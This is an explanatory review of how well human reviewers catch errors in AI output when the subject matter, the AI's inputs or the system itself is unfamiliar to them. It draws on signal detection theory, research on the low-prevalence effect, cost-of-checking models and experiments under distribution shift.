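# How well human reviewers catch AI errors in unfamiliar contexts

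## What reviewing an AI's output involves and how error detection is measured

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, an analyst at an investment fund might use an AI system to collect greenhouse-gas figures from companies' annual reports. The system reads each report, which may run to two hundred pages, and copies out the company's direct emissions for the past year, say 41,200 tonnes. The analyst finds the table in the report and decides whether to accept, correct or reject the figure. The system may have copied the previous year's column, mistaken the emissions from purchased electricity for direct ones, or missed a note that the table is in thousands of tonnes. Such errors produce plausible figures, so an analyst who does not know how companies lay out these tables may find 41,200 on the page and wrongly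 accept it. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments on this type of work, in which participants validated information that an AI system had extracted from documents.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats such checking as part of human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It lists three aims for oversight, in rising order of difficulty: having a person take over when the system fails, having a person detect faulty outputs and decide whether to override them, and having people and the system together do better than either would alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Testing oversight against that standard requires counting the errors reviewers catch and miss, not just confirming that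 someone checked, and repeating the count when the work changes.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

The fund might move its analyst to checking figures that the AI has copied from drug trial reports. The AI may handle these documents well, but the subject is new to the analyst, who no longer knows which numbers are unusual or where mistakes are easy to make.

The analyst might instead stay with emissions while the fund starts to feed the system scanned reports from small mining companies, when its developers had trained it on the tidy reports of large firms. These inputs are new to the AI, or "out-of-distribution" in machine-learning terms, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, give the example of a system that learns to predict reoffending from older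 defendants and then has to judge younger ones. The AI's accuracy can drop sharply on such cases, but Liu, Lai and Tan expected people to spot more of its mistakes there, because human judgement may remain reliable when the patterns the AI learned no longer hold. It is therefore unclear whether this kind of change makes reviewers worse at detecting errors.

In the remaining case, the subject and the documents stay the same, but the system or its deployment is new to the reviewer. The fund may have switched to another vendor's tool or begun to pass the figures straight to a trading program. The analyst learned when to be suspicious under the old arrangement. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, argues that a habit of relying on the AI, formed while it was dependable, can do harm once the AI's quality drops. This can happen even if nobody replaces the system,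 since a model's performance can also degrade over time, as Gaube and colleagues note.

In practice, these changes often happen together. A hospital that installs a scan-reading tool developed elsewhere may give the tool unfamiliar patients and its radiologists an unfamiliar tool at the same time. If the radiologists then miss more errors, the hospital cannot tell from the total which change was responsible.

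### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for suspicion

Every output in a test is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or flags it (correcting and rejecting both count as flagging). Two rates follow:

- hit rate = wrong outputs flagged ÷ all wrong outputs
- false-alarm rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs

A reviewer who accepts a wrong output overrelies on the AI, and one who rejects a correct output underrelies on it. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. An analyst shows automation bias if they see a different number in the right table but accept the AI's figure anyway. An analyst who cannot read the table may accept the same figure out of ignorance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments,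 Raees and Papangelis (2026) also distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, and people sometimes follow a system they do not trust.

The hit rate alone says little about skill, because anyone can raise it by flagging more. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with picking out signals from noise, deals with this problem, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Suppose that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some correct figures look strange and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags everything above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of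 the threshold, measured from the midpoint between those averages. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the center of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer flags wrong and correct outputs equally often. A reviewer with a positive c flags an output only when quite suspicious, while one with a negative c flags readily. The formulas assume, more for convenience than because of evidence, that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs.

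Studies define a hit differently, so comparing them requires checking each definition. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, defines a hit as rejecting a flawed recommendation, which matches the definition above. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting wrong advice. For the same set of cases, d′ is the same under both conventions, but c has the opposite sign.

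### An example with 1,000 outputs

In the following invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs in a familiar setting and then 1,000 in an unfamiliar one. The AI makes more errors in the unfamiliar setting, and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 (10%) | 250 (25%) |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
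| Wrong outputs flagged | 80 | 125 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 125 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 75 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 810 | 675 |
| Share wrong among accepted outputs | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 125 of 800 (15.6%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Criterion c | 0.2 | 0.6 |

About one in six of the accepted figures is now wrong, up from one in forty. Neither change alone would have raised the error rate this much. If the AI had got worse but the reviewer still caught 80% of its errors, 6.9% of the accepted figures would be wrong. If the reviewer had caught only 50% of the errors but the AI had stayed the same, 5.8% would be wrong.

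Here c rises because the wrong outputs have come to look more like the correct ones, which lowers the midpoint between the two groups and leaves the reviewer's threshold further above it. The false-alarm rate is unchanged, so the threshold itself has not moved on the scale of suspicion, and the rise in c does not mean that the reviewer has become more lenient.

A reviewer could recover part of the loss by being more suspicious. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states that the best threshold depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the theory's standard form, the best threshold, or criterion, is c = ln(β) ÷ d′, where β is the ratio of correct to wrong outputs multiplied by the ratio of a false alarm's cost to a missed error's cost. If the reviewer's original threshold was the best one, a missed error must have been five to six times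 as costly as a false alarm. At the same relative cost, the best policy after the move is to flag about 44% of the correct outputs to catch 87% of the wrong ones. More than half of all outputs would then go back for rechecking, and about 7% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, suffers too. Say that the reviewer claims to be 98% sure of every output she accepts. Before the move she is right about 810 of 830, or 97.6%, and her claim is almost exactly true. Afterwards she is right about 675 of 800, or 84.4%, and if she still says 98% she is overconfident by nearly 14 points. Her daily work may give her no reason to revise the claim. Of her 170 flags before the move, 80 hit real errors (47%); of her 200 flags afterwards, 125 do (63%). A supervisor who looked only into flagged outputs would conclude that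 she was getting better. (Many papers on AI advice use "calibration" for something else, the match between people's trust in a system and the system's actual quality.)

### What accuracy and override rates leave out

Experiments often summarise performance as overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that the reviewer handles correctly. In the example, accuracy falls only from 89% to 80%, while the number of errors let through rises sixfold. Comparing the reviewer with the AI alone even makes the reviewer seem more useful after the move. Before it, the AI is right 90% of the time, so the careful reviewer lowers accuracy by one point, and a person who accepted every output would score higher without catching any errors. Afterwards, the AI is right 75% of the time and the reviewer raises accuracy by five points.

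The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer flags, can also mislead. It rises from 17% to 20%, which a manager could mistake for greater vigilance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how weakly the rate at which people follow an AI is related to the accuracy of their decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of yes-or-no decisions and a person follows 70% of its recommendations. Between 40% and 100% of the final decisions could be correct, depending on which recommendations the person follows, and someone who chose at random would average 58%. Opposite changes in behaviour can also produce the same accuracy. In another hypothetical case from the paper, two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one by making people follow the AI far less and the other by making them follow it far more.

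Benk and Miller observed a milder version of this. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations based on GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had prepared in advance and set to be right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who saw a recommendation had a shifted criterion, meaning they required less evidence before declaring a theme present. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this effect. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but shifted their criterion just as much. A hit in this study meant detecting a real theme, so the shift concerns evidence about the task and only indirectly suspicion of the AI. The participants were laypeople, and each saw only 20 puzzles.

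The simplest way to get a perfect hit rate is to reject every output. In the first setting of the example, this would catch all 100 errors but also discard 900 correct outputs, and the analyst would have to copy the figures by hand again. The false-alarm rate would also be 100%, so the reviewer would show no sensitivity. Because z(100%) is infinite, researchers adjust such rates before computing d′. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs, the two rates then cancel and d′ is zero. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a person who overrides every recommendation from the AI that is right 70% of the time ends up 30% accurate. Liu makes the same objection to equating resilience with resistance, and mentions that in one dataset of art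 judgements, the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

### Judgements before and after the advice

When a reviewer accepts a correct figure, she may have recognised that it was correct, or she may have arrived at the same figure herself and learned nothing from the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities by asking for a judgement first, then showing the AI's advice, then asking for a final judgement. They set aside the cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can say whom the person relied on there, and compute two ratios from the rest:

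- relative AI reliance = initial errors that the person corrects by following correct advice ÷ all cases with an initial error and correct advice
- relative self-reliance = correct initial judgements that the person keeps against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct initial judgement and wrong advice

They tested the measures on 200 online participants who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with the help of a simple text classifier, a much weaker kind of AI than today's language models. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the classifier's advice was wrong. Participants who started out wrong accepted correct advice in about 30% of cases, and those who started out right rejected wrong advice in about 72%. When the classifier also highlighted the words behind its classification, the first rate rose to 39% and the second stayed about the same, at 69%. *When Modalities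 (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar split with explanations in natural language. These raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but did not measurably improve error detection. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Relative self-reliance can also hide a drop in accuracy when the subject is new to the reviewer, because it leaves out cases in which the reviewer and the AI are both wrong. Those cases become more common when a person lacks the knowledge to judge. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases in a familiar field and 100 in an unfamiliar one. On her own, an analyst judges 70 of the familiar cases and 30 of the unfamiliar ones correctly, and she keeps 72% of her correct judgements in each field after seeing the AI's advice.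 Her relative self-reliance is 72% in both, but she ends up with about 50 right answers in the familiar field and 22 in the unfamiliar one. Liu guards against this by reporting, for all cases with wrong advice, the share that people judge correctly before the advice, the share after it, and the difference.

These comparisons require an initial judgement, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. But Schoeffer and colleagues observe that in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and answering first may anchor the second answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, many of them doing tasks outside their expertise. About a third of the experiments simulated the AI. Results from people who are new to a subject can show how well novices review, but not how much skill experienced reviewers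 keep when they change fields, because novices had no earlier competence in the task to lose.

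## What theory predicts when a reviewer changes field

How much skill an experienced reviewer keeps after changing field depends on what the skill consists of. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) address this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They came from rival schools: Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who judge well under pressure. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which an expert matches something in the situation to a pattern in memory and recalls the answer.

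### Cues that a reviewer has had the chance to learn

If intuition is recognition, people can acquire trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relation to what is being judged. People must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. Researchers found that a few of the signs these nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had just moved from an adult ward might well have misread them.

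The analyst who moves from emissions tables to drug trial reports is in a similar position. The reports may be just as regular as the tables, but she has yet to learn their cues. Her sensitivity (d′) should therefore drop as soon as she moves and recover only if she finds out which of her judgements were wrong. If her supervisor investigates only the outputs she flags, she never hears about the errors she accepted, so experience alone may not make her better. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A reviewer could be misled in a similar way if she checks new outputs against a database of figures she accepted earlier.

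Skill can be narrower than a profession. Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may do much worse with signs of fraud, though this example comes from a personal communication from Shanteau. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions. A reviewer could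 therefore be less skilled at a new task within her own field, for instance if she moves from checking copied numbers to checking an AI's summary of a company's climate strategy.

Most of this evidence concerns people making their own judgements, and checking someone else's answer can be easier. Someone who can't think of the word that links "dive", "light" and "rocket" can still see that "sky" fits once they hear it. Weaker chess players can likewise follow a champion's move that they would not have found. A reviewer might therefore keep some ability to check answers in a field where they could not have produced them.

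But recognising a right answer is different from noticing a wrong one. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Between about 50% and 90% of students, depending on the university, answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. Adding the two prices would show them their mistake, but many never do. Plausible AI output may discourage checking in the same way.

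### Polish as a substitute for correctness

Reviewers who cannot judge the content still have to decide. Psychologists use the term "attribute substitution" for answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Kahneman and Klein's example is a student named Julie who could read fluently at age four. Most people who are asked to guess her final university grades choose a grade about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related.

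It is easier for a reviewer to judge whether an output sounds correct than whether it is correct. Stein applies this idea to AI in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, arguing that people without expertise treat fluency, structure and confidence as evidence of quality. This is an opinion essay that credits three chatbots as co-authors and presents no data of its own, so it offers only a hypothesis.

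The damage from relying on polish would depend on how well polish tracks accuracy. If an AI's wrong answers were garbled or hesitant, a reviewer with no knowledge of the subject could still catch many of them. If wrong and correct answers are equally fluent, long and assured, she cannot use these features to tell them apart (d′ = 0), however strict she is. She would also reject correct answers that are clumsily written. Kahneman and Klein hold that people rely on such shortcuts only where they lack skill, so polish should influence the same reviewer more in a new field than in her old one.

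A reviewer who changes field may not feel less confident when she is wrong. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, and that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. An emissions analyst could therefore be as sure about a coherent but wrong summary of a drug trial as she used to be about emissions.

### Errors that seldom appear

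A reviewer can miss errors for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people searching images become much less accurate when the target is rare. In later experiments, reviewed by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else. Errors are rare targets for someone reviewing an AI that is usually right, so this low-prevalence effect predicts that the reviewer will catch a smaller share of its errors as the AI improves.

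Each type of error may be much rarer than errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. An AI that gets 5% of its figures wrong may overlook a note saying that figures are in thousands of tonnes only once in a thousand reports.

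Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether the rarity of targets changes sensitivity or the criterion. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, with an average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The size of the criterion shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the direction of the shift was consistent.

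A higher threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.1, wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half of the outputs are wrong, her best threshold catches 85% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, the best threshold catches only 21%, because most of the extra flags from a lower one would fall on correct outputs. Keeping that threshold becomes a problem if errors become more common. If the AI is now wrong 25% of the time and its errors are as recognisable as before, she should lower her threshold far enough to catch 70% of them, but with her old threshold she still catches 21%.

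Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that a threshold can carry over in this way (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). They showed 51 people colored dots on a scale from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share of dots from the blue half of the scale fell from 50% to 10% without warning. When people were told after every answer whether it was right, they became more reluctant to call a dot blue, while d′ stayed about the same. Those who then repeated the task without feedback seemed to keep this reluctance, even though the new round began with 50% blue dots.

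Adding more reviewers might not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. Students who knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking the majority vote of seven judgements raised the miss rate further, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give.

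A shifted criterion may not be the whole explanation. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) observed in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that people also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare, as if they gave up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A reviewer who stops reading before she reaches an error won't catch it, however suspicious she is of what she has read.

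Practice at finding one type of rare error may also do little to help people find another. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted extra targets among the real ones and told participants afterward where each planted target had been. This raised the hit rate for real targets without raising false alarms. But when people had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had been planted. By analogy, training on planted unit errors in emissions tables would do little to help an analyst spot a swapped treatment group in a drug trial.

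Visual search is an imperfect analogy for AI review because a person searching for a T knows what she is looking for, while a reviewer often does not know what the next error will look like. A closer parallel comes from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a 2024 study in which a simulated AI drew boxes around letters it had supposedly identified as targets. As the AI became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted boxes around the wrong letter.

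### When checking is worth the cost

Reviewers may also miss errors because they decide, reasonably, that looking for them is not worth the effort. If nobody checks an output, the expected loss is the probability of an error times the loss it causes. Checking removes only the share of this loss that comes from errors the reviewer would find, and it costs something every time. So checking pays when

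probability of error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of checking

With invented numbers, the rule gives the following results per output:

| | Probability of error | Chance of finding it | Loss avoided | Benefit of checking | Cost of checking | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar field | 0.1 | 0.8 | $50 | $4 | $3 | Yes |
| New field | 0.2 | 0.3 | $50 | $3 | $4 | No |
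| New field, doubled loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | $100 | $6 | $4 | Yes |

The AI makes twice as many errors in the new field, but checking now costs more than it saves because the reviewer finds so few of them and takes longer. A reviewer who follows the rule would therefore stop checking, even though the expected loss from unchecked outputs doubles from $5 to $10.

Doubling the loss makes checking worthwhile again, but the reviewer still misses 70% of the errors. Higher stakes can lead her to check, which experiments on incentives can test, but they do not improve her ability to find errors. At the original loss of $50, checking breaks even once she can find 40% of the errors, and any further improvement makes checking more worthwhile and lets fewer errors through. The rule leaves out false alarms, whose cost would make checking somewhat less worthwhile in every row.

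The rule treats the chance of finding an error as fixed, although a reviewer can usually raise it by spending more time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, allows for this in a mathematical model in which the chance of having found an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Call the cost of an undetected error L and the cost of repairing a detected one R, both in minutes, and let q be the AI's error rate. Then:

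- error rate below which checking does not pay: q† = κ ÷ (L − R)
- best checking time when q is above q†: κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

With κ = 5, L = 600 and R = 10, q† is about 0.85%. If the AI's true error rate is above q†, a reviewer who knows that rate and checks for the best length of time will leave an undetected error in about 0.85% of outputs. She checks for longer when the AI is less accurate, so this share doesn't rise with the AI's error rate.

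This reassuring result no longer holds when a reviewer changes field, because κ goes up. Suppose that errors take four times as long to find, so κ = 20, and that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Even though the best checking time rises from about 12 to 22 minutes, the share of outputs with an undetected error quadruples to 3.4%. If the reviewer also still believes, as in her old field, that the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, she will see no point in checking and let through all 10%.

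Lijo tested the effect of such a mistaken belief only on an AI reviewer. When told that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each document and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when told the true rate. The effect on people may be less clear-cut. The theoretical model also assumes that a reviewer would eventually find every error, which is optimistic for someone who wouldn't recognise an error even when looking at it.

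### Why newcomers might catch more

Changing field could instead make a reviewer more suspicious. In the experiment with colored dots, people who had not yet done the round with feedback called more dots blue once blue became rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are saying "no" and compensate, whereas people who get feedback learn that many of their mistakes are false alarms. A newcomer who has accepted fifty outputs in a row without feedback might similarly start flagging doubtful ones. Support for this is modest, because Caruso and colleagues note that in more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous cells, withholding feedback removed the reluctance to report rare targets but did not reliably make people report more of them.

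The experts Klein studied can often tell when a situation is abnormal, and some physicians sense that a case fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search. Engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse judgements outside their competence. Kahneman was more struck by professionals who apply their knowledge to a neighbouring problem without realising that it no longer works. Some financial analysts, for example, understand a company well and wrongly think they can tell whether its shares are cheap. Klein and Kahneman agree that real experts know when they do not know, and that non-experts lack this awareness. An experienced reviewer in a new field is an expert in her old field but not in the new one, so it is unclear whether she will recognise what she does not know.

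The case for optimism is stronger where the inputs are new to the AI but the subject is familiar to the reviewer. Kahneman and Klein state that an algorithm is suitable only where changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and that people must watch for such changes. Liu, Lai and Tan followed the same logic when they expected people to spot more of an AI's mistakes on unusual cases. An AI may misread a smudge on a scanned page as an extra digit in a small mine's emissions figure, but an analyst who knows emissions will see that the mine cannot pollute as much as a national power company. She loses this advantage if the subject is also new to her.

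Even a knowledgeable reviewer has to notice that the AI has become unreliable. In the 2024 study with boxes around letters, participants who recognised that the simulated AI was performing poorly found more of the targets it had missed. Those who overestimated its accuracy did much worse.

### Results that would separate the accounts

A fall in the hit rate after a change of field would fit several of these accounts. An experiment could separate them by starting all reviewers in the same subject, some with a reliable AI and others with an unreliable one. Half of each group would then switch to a new subject, and the AI would make errors at the same rate for everyone from then on.

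| Account | Expected result | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill depends on learned cues | Lower d′ in the new subject, whichever AI came before | Practice with feedback in the new subject |
| Polish replaces judgement | More fluent errors accepted and more clumsy correct outputs rejected in the new subject | Rewording outputs without changing their content |
| Threshold carries over | Fewer wrong and fewer correct outputs flagged after the reliable AI, in either subject | Telling reviewers the true error rate |
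| Checking does not pay | Less time spent checking in the new subject | Raising the loss from an error |
| Newcomers are suspicious | More wrong and more correct outputs flagged in the new subject | Evidence that the AI is reliable there |

The experiment would need another group of reviewers to test whether people cope better than the AI with unusual inputs. These reviewers would stay in their own field but receive documents unlike those the AI was trained on. If the optimistic account is right, d′ should rise in this group, because the AI's errors would be easier to recognise.

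In a new subject, correct outputs may look as strange as wrong ones, and a reviewer who has not changed her threshold would then flag more of both. Hit and false-alarm rates cannot distinguish this from a deliberate increase in suspicion. Asking reviewers how sure they are would at least show whether they notice the limits of their own skill. If their confidence falls along with d′, they know that they are worse at spotting errors in the new subject and can ask for help, but if only d′ falls, they have no reason to ask.

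## Experiments that change the AI's inputs or reliability

If people handle unusual cases better than an AI does, they should catch more of its errors on inputs unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan tested this in 2021 with three prediction tasks. In the pretrial task, people read a short profile of someone who had been arrested and predicted whether they would break the terms of their release before trial, for instance by missing a court date. In the reoffending task, people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the biography task, they read a few lines about someone and chose that person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher.

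### Defendants and biographies unlike the training data

The researchers created unfamiliar inputs by leaving one kind of case out of the AI's training. In the pretrial task, the AI trained only on defendants aged 25 or over and was then tested on younger ones as well. The reoffending task used the same design with a cut-off of 26. In the biography task, the AI trained on texts of at least 281 characters and was then tested on shorter ones as well. The researchers compared several splits and kept those that reduced the AI's accuracy most, so the results don't show how much an ordinary shift would reduce it. The AI was a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or personal detail, and it was much weaker than today's language models.

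Each task had 1,296 crowd workers, split into six equal groups. Three groups saw the AI's predictions while they judged, two saw them only during a few practice cases, and one never saw them. Everyone judged ten cases similar to the AI's training data and ten unlike it, with nothing on the screen to show which were which. The table gives the accuracy of the AI and of the group that never saw its predictions.

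| Task | Inputs | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | Like the training data | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial | Unlike it (under 25) | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Like the training data | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | Unlike it (under 26) | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biography | Like the training data | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Biography | Unlike it (short texts) | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI was less accurate on the unfamiliar inputs in every task. People working alone also did worse on young defendants, but better on short biographies. The shift therefore changed how hard the cases were for people as well as for the AI, which makes the results harder to interpret.

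In the pretrial task, all six groups agreed less often with the AI's wrong predictions when the defendant was young. People who could see the predictions therefore had a higher hit rate, but their false-alarm rate also rose because they agreed less often with correct predictions. In the reoffending task, agreement with wrong predictions fell reliably in three of the six groups, and only one of those three could see the predictions.

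In the biography task, by contrast, people agreed with the AI slightly more often overall on short texts. The difference was less than four percentage points and was reliable in only one group. People accepted more of the AI's correct answers and about as many of its wrong ones. This is an improvement because they raised fewer false alarms, but they did not catch more errors.

In the pretrial task, agreement with the AI's wrong predictions fell even in the group that never saw them. Those people cannot have been detecting the AI's errors, and just judged young defendants less like the AI did. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that people in the other groups noticed when the AI was unreliable. Only one of the three groups that saw its predictions about young defendants accepted correct predictions reliably more often than wrong ones, and the same was true in the reoffending task.

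The results for older defendants are worse still. People tended to match the AI's wrong predictions at least as often as its correct ones. Someone who judged these defendants with 61% accuracy, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would match about 61% of its correct predictions and 39% of its wrong ones. People and the AI must therefore have made many of the same mistakes about older defendants, perhaps because both relied on the same details in the profile. They shared fewer mistakes about young defendants, so more of the AI's errors about them were ones people would not have made.

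Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show mathematically why such overlap matters to someone who takes an AI into a new use. In their model, the person and the AI each have a noisy estimate of some true quantity. The person knows how noisy her own estimate is but not how good the AI's is. She wants a rule for combining the two that never does worse than ignoring the AI, whatever the AI's quality within the range she considers possible, and sometimes does better. When the AI's errors tend to go in the same direction as hers, such a rule exists only if

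greatest plausible overlap in errors < smallest plausible link between AI and truth × share of noise in her own estimate

The overlap and the link are both covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together. In an invented example where the link is at least 0.4, the overlap must stay below 0.2 if half of the variation in her estimates is noise, and below 0.08 if she is more skilled and only a fifth is noise. So a skilled person needs the AI to make different mistakes from her own before she can safely gain from it. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and by language models and found that their errors tended to coincide. Instructing the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it. Their analysis concerns forecasts rather than review, but a reviewer is also unlikely to flag an error she would have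 made herself.

In the experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan, people with the AI's help did not reliably beat the AI alone on familiar or unfamiliar inputs. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar inputs, mainly because the AI was less accurate on them. In the pretrial task, people working alone were 7.5 points less accurate than the AI on familiar inputs and 0.9 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones, although their own accuracy fell by five points. Some groups could change a defendant's details and see how this affected the prediction. In the pretrial and reoffending tasks, these groups rated the AI's help as more useful than groups without this tool did, but they agreed with its wrong predictions just as often.

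### Why another experiment found more reliance

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance on AI under covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, report that Chiang and Yin found people relied on the AI more for inputs unlike its training data, where it was less accurate. This contradicts the results for young defendants but matches those for short biographies.

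One difference, as Liu, Lai and Tan point out, is that Chiang and Yin's participants knew about the shift. If anything, that should have made them more careful. Perhaps people who learn that a case is unusual doubt their own judgement more than the AI's, but this is a guess. Other studies disagree about the effect of such knowledge. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants trusted health predictions less when a low score indicated that the input was unlike the training data. But *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found, in an experiment with 175 adults, that people trusted wrong recommendations even when told that the system was not confident.

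Knowledge of the task does not explain the clash either. People have stronger intuitions about professions than about who will reoffend, and they overrode the AI's wrong answers more often in the biography task than in the other two. But if this knowledge had also helped them cope with the shift, they should have caught a larger share of the errors on short biographies, and they did not. Suresh and colleagues found that people trusted wrong recommendations even in tasks they usually got right alone. Knowing a subject may therefore help people catch more errors without making them more alert when the AI is given unfamiliar inputs.

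The size of the AI's decline fits the results of the three tasks a little better. The AI lost 13.4 points in the pretrial task and 9.4 in the reoffending task, where agreement fell, and 7.5 in the biography task, where agreement rose slightly. But the last two declines are close in size, while agreement changed by about ten points in the reoffending task and hardly at all in the biography task. Three tasks are also too few to establish a pattern.

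The AI's accuracy relative to the person's may matter more than how much it has declined. On young defendants, the AI was no better than people working alone, so there was little reason to follow it. On short biographies, it was still eight points better, so following it more often was sensible even though it had got worse. Chiang and Yin's result would be less worrying if their AI also remained more accurate than the participants. An experiment could test this by using the same task throughout and separately varying what people know about the shift and how far the AI's accuracy falls.

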